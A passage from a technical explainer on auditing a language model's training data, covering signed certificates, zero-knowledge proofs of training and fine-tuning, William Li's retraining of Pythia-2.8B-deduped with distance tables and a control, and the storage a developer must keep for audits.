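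Liu and Sharma's most important assumption is that the developer can't alter the program that writes the certificate or extract its signing keys. The program runs on a machine the developer controls, and the keys are hidden in deliberately tangled code. This is a strong assumption, since in 2004 cryptographers broke the early design for such code that the paper cites. Liu and Sharma report that an AI agent, Kimi K3, failed to forge a certificate in eight hours, but they acknowledge that nobody has done a full professional security audit. Running the program under hardware attestation would be safer.

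The certificate also doesn't cover how the starting weights were produced. For Clinic-7B, the auditor would have to compare them with Heron's published weights, because the lab could otherwise train on the forbidden letters first and start the certified run afterwards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these methods require the auditor to trust some program or see some private material, but a zero-knowledge proof requires neither. It lets the auditor verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the numbers used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that works like a hash and prevents later changes to the weights and data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a certain answer, proofs of every training step, and proofs of one property of the training.

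Proving every training step gives the strongest evidence, but it is slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. At that speed, 143,000 steps would take six years. Liu and Sharma say another system, zkDL, needs less than a second per step for a model of the same size, which is tiny by current standards.

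Fine-tuning with an adapter is easier to prove because the base model stays fixed and few numbers change. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof fails if the developer uses an item outside the approved dataset, changes the settings, or skips or reorders updates. The proof identifies the data only by its hash, so somebody still has to check that the approved dataset contains no refused letters.

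Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, report proofs for language models that take less than a second to produce, because they don't prove the training steps. An authority, such as a health regulator, first signs a description of an approved dataset. For each layer, the developer calculates the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, Δ*W*, and multiplies it by a vector *v* derived from secret values tied to the signed description:

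*B* = ⟨Δ*W*, *v*⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. The proof shows that the authority's signature is valid, that the developer calculated Δ*W* and *B* correctly, and that the proof belongs to a particular question and answer.

None of the checks that Namazi and colleagues describe involves a training step, so the checks don't support their claim that the model couldn't have reached its state without the approved data. The lab could train on the forbidden letters, calculate Δ*W* from the result, combine it with the *v* for an approved dataset, and still pass every check. Their formal definition of a forgery covers only descriptions that the authority never signed. ZKPROV therefore shows that a developer has attached an approved label to a set of weights. An ordinary signature shows nearly the same thing, but ZKPROV also keeps the weights and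 data private.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that committed weights achieve a stated score on a chosen set of texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. A good score doesn't show which data produced the weights. But the method can also compare two checkpoints, so a developer might be able to use it to run Choi and colleagues' memorization test without revealing any weights.

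### Retraining Pythia-2.8B-deduped

William Li's *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* is the most complete public attempt to check a language model's stated data by retraining. Li wanted to know whether EleutherAI had trained Pythia-2.8B-deduped on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version.

Li credits the suspicion only to "some researchers" who traced the data behind open models. These are probably Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose 2025 test of training order linked this model to the standard Pile.

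Li resumed training from EleutherAI's own step 0 checkpoint, which removed any difference in the starting weights. The checkpoint came from a repository without the duplicated checkpoints found elsewhere in the series. Li then trained one copy on each version of the Pile and measured how far each was from EleutherAI's published checkpoint.

EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs, which together processed all 1,024 sequences of a step at once. Li had at most 16, so each GPU had to process several smaller groups per step and add up the results before updating the weights. The table gives the L2 (straight-line) distance for every setting in which Li tried both versions. A smaller distance means a closer match.

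| Hardware | Groups per step | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 GPUs | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A100 GPUs | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 8 A40 GPUs | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 GPUs, newer software | 16 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| 8 A40 GPUs | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The standard Pile was closer every time, by 5% to 12%. The number of groups had a larger effect than the data, probably because it changes the order in which the GPUs add and round numbers. The type of GPU and the software version made little difference.

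As a control, Li did the same with Pythia-70M-deduped, which nobody suspected of having the wrong data. Here the deduplicated Pile came closer.

| Step | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 5.06 | 3.89 |
| 512 | 42.33 | 38.11 |
| 1,000 | 121.67 | 113.34 |

The control makes the result much more persuasive because it shows that the method doesn't simply favour the standard Pile. Li also compared the published 2.8B model with an earlier generation of Pythia models at four points in training. Each time, the published model was closer to the earlier standard model than to the earlier deduplicated one, though Li calls this an extremely noisy signal.

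None of the runs matched EleutherAI's weights exactly, and there are other reasons for caution. The five settings share the same starting weights and data, so they aren't five independent tests. The similarity scores for the 2.8B runs were all above 0.9999, which also suggests that Li compared them very early in training, when the weights had hardly changed.

Li also trained the 70M model on the ordinary deduplicated Pile, whose texts are in a different order from those in the preshuffled copy. At step 128 the distance was 5.14, slightly worse than the 5.06 for the standard Pile. The form of the data can therefore matter as much as the version, and a closer match could partly reflect the order of the texts.

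Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Kuditipudi and colleagues used a different method and their results agree with Li's, so a mislabelled model is the most likely explanation. If the training software had recorded a hash of each batch at the time, those hashes could have settled the question in minutes.

### What a developer has to keep

All of these checks require the developer to save the right material during training. The table gives the estimated storage for a run like Pythia-2.8B's, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

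| What to keep | Approximate size | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of each batch, in order | 4.6 MB | Checking that a copy of the data is the one in the log |
| The tokenized text, in training order | 600 GB | Repeating a stretch, or testing memorization |
| The starting state and 143 later checkpoints, with optimizer state | 4.8 TB | Repeating any stretch without starting from the beginning |
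| Code, software versions, random seeds, settings and the arrangement of GPUs | A few gigabytes | Keeping rounding differences small |

The checkpoints take up most of the space. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint used to resume training needs about 12 bytes per parameter, or 33 gigabytes for this model. The weights alone, at 16 bits each, take less than 6 gigabytes. They are enough for the memorization test but not for an accurate rerun.

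At a typical cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, the whole record would cost about $110 a month to store. Ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model such as Clinic-7B would take 840 gigabytes and cost about $17 a month. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 100 checkpoints would take 1.9 petabytes and cost about $38,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. Saving half as many checkpoints halves the storage cost, but the auditor then has to repeat stretches of training twice as long, which gives rounding differences more time to grow.

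Software details are the easiest part to neglect. Li found two software setups in EleutherAI's repository and had to ask EleutherAI's staff which one they had used for Pythia. The arrangement of the GPUs deserves the same care, since it affected Li's results more than anything else.

The developer should also list all these files in a manifest and have the manifest's root hash timestamped as soon as training ends, before any dispute can begin.

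If the clinic withdraws its letters before anyone asks for an audit, the lab has to delete its copies, and nobody can then repeat the training steps that used them. The lab can prepare by having an outside auditor check a random sample of steps soon after training and sign the result. It can keep the batch hashes if it hashed each letter together with a random number and deletes that number too.
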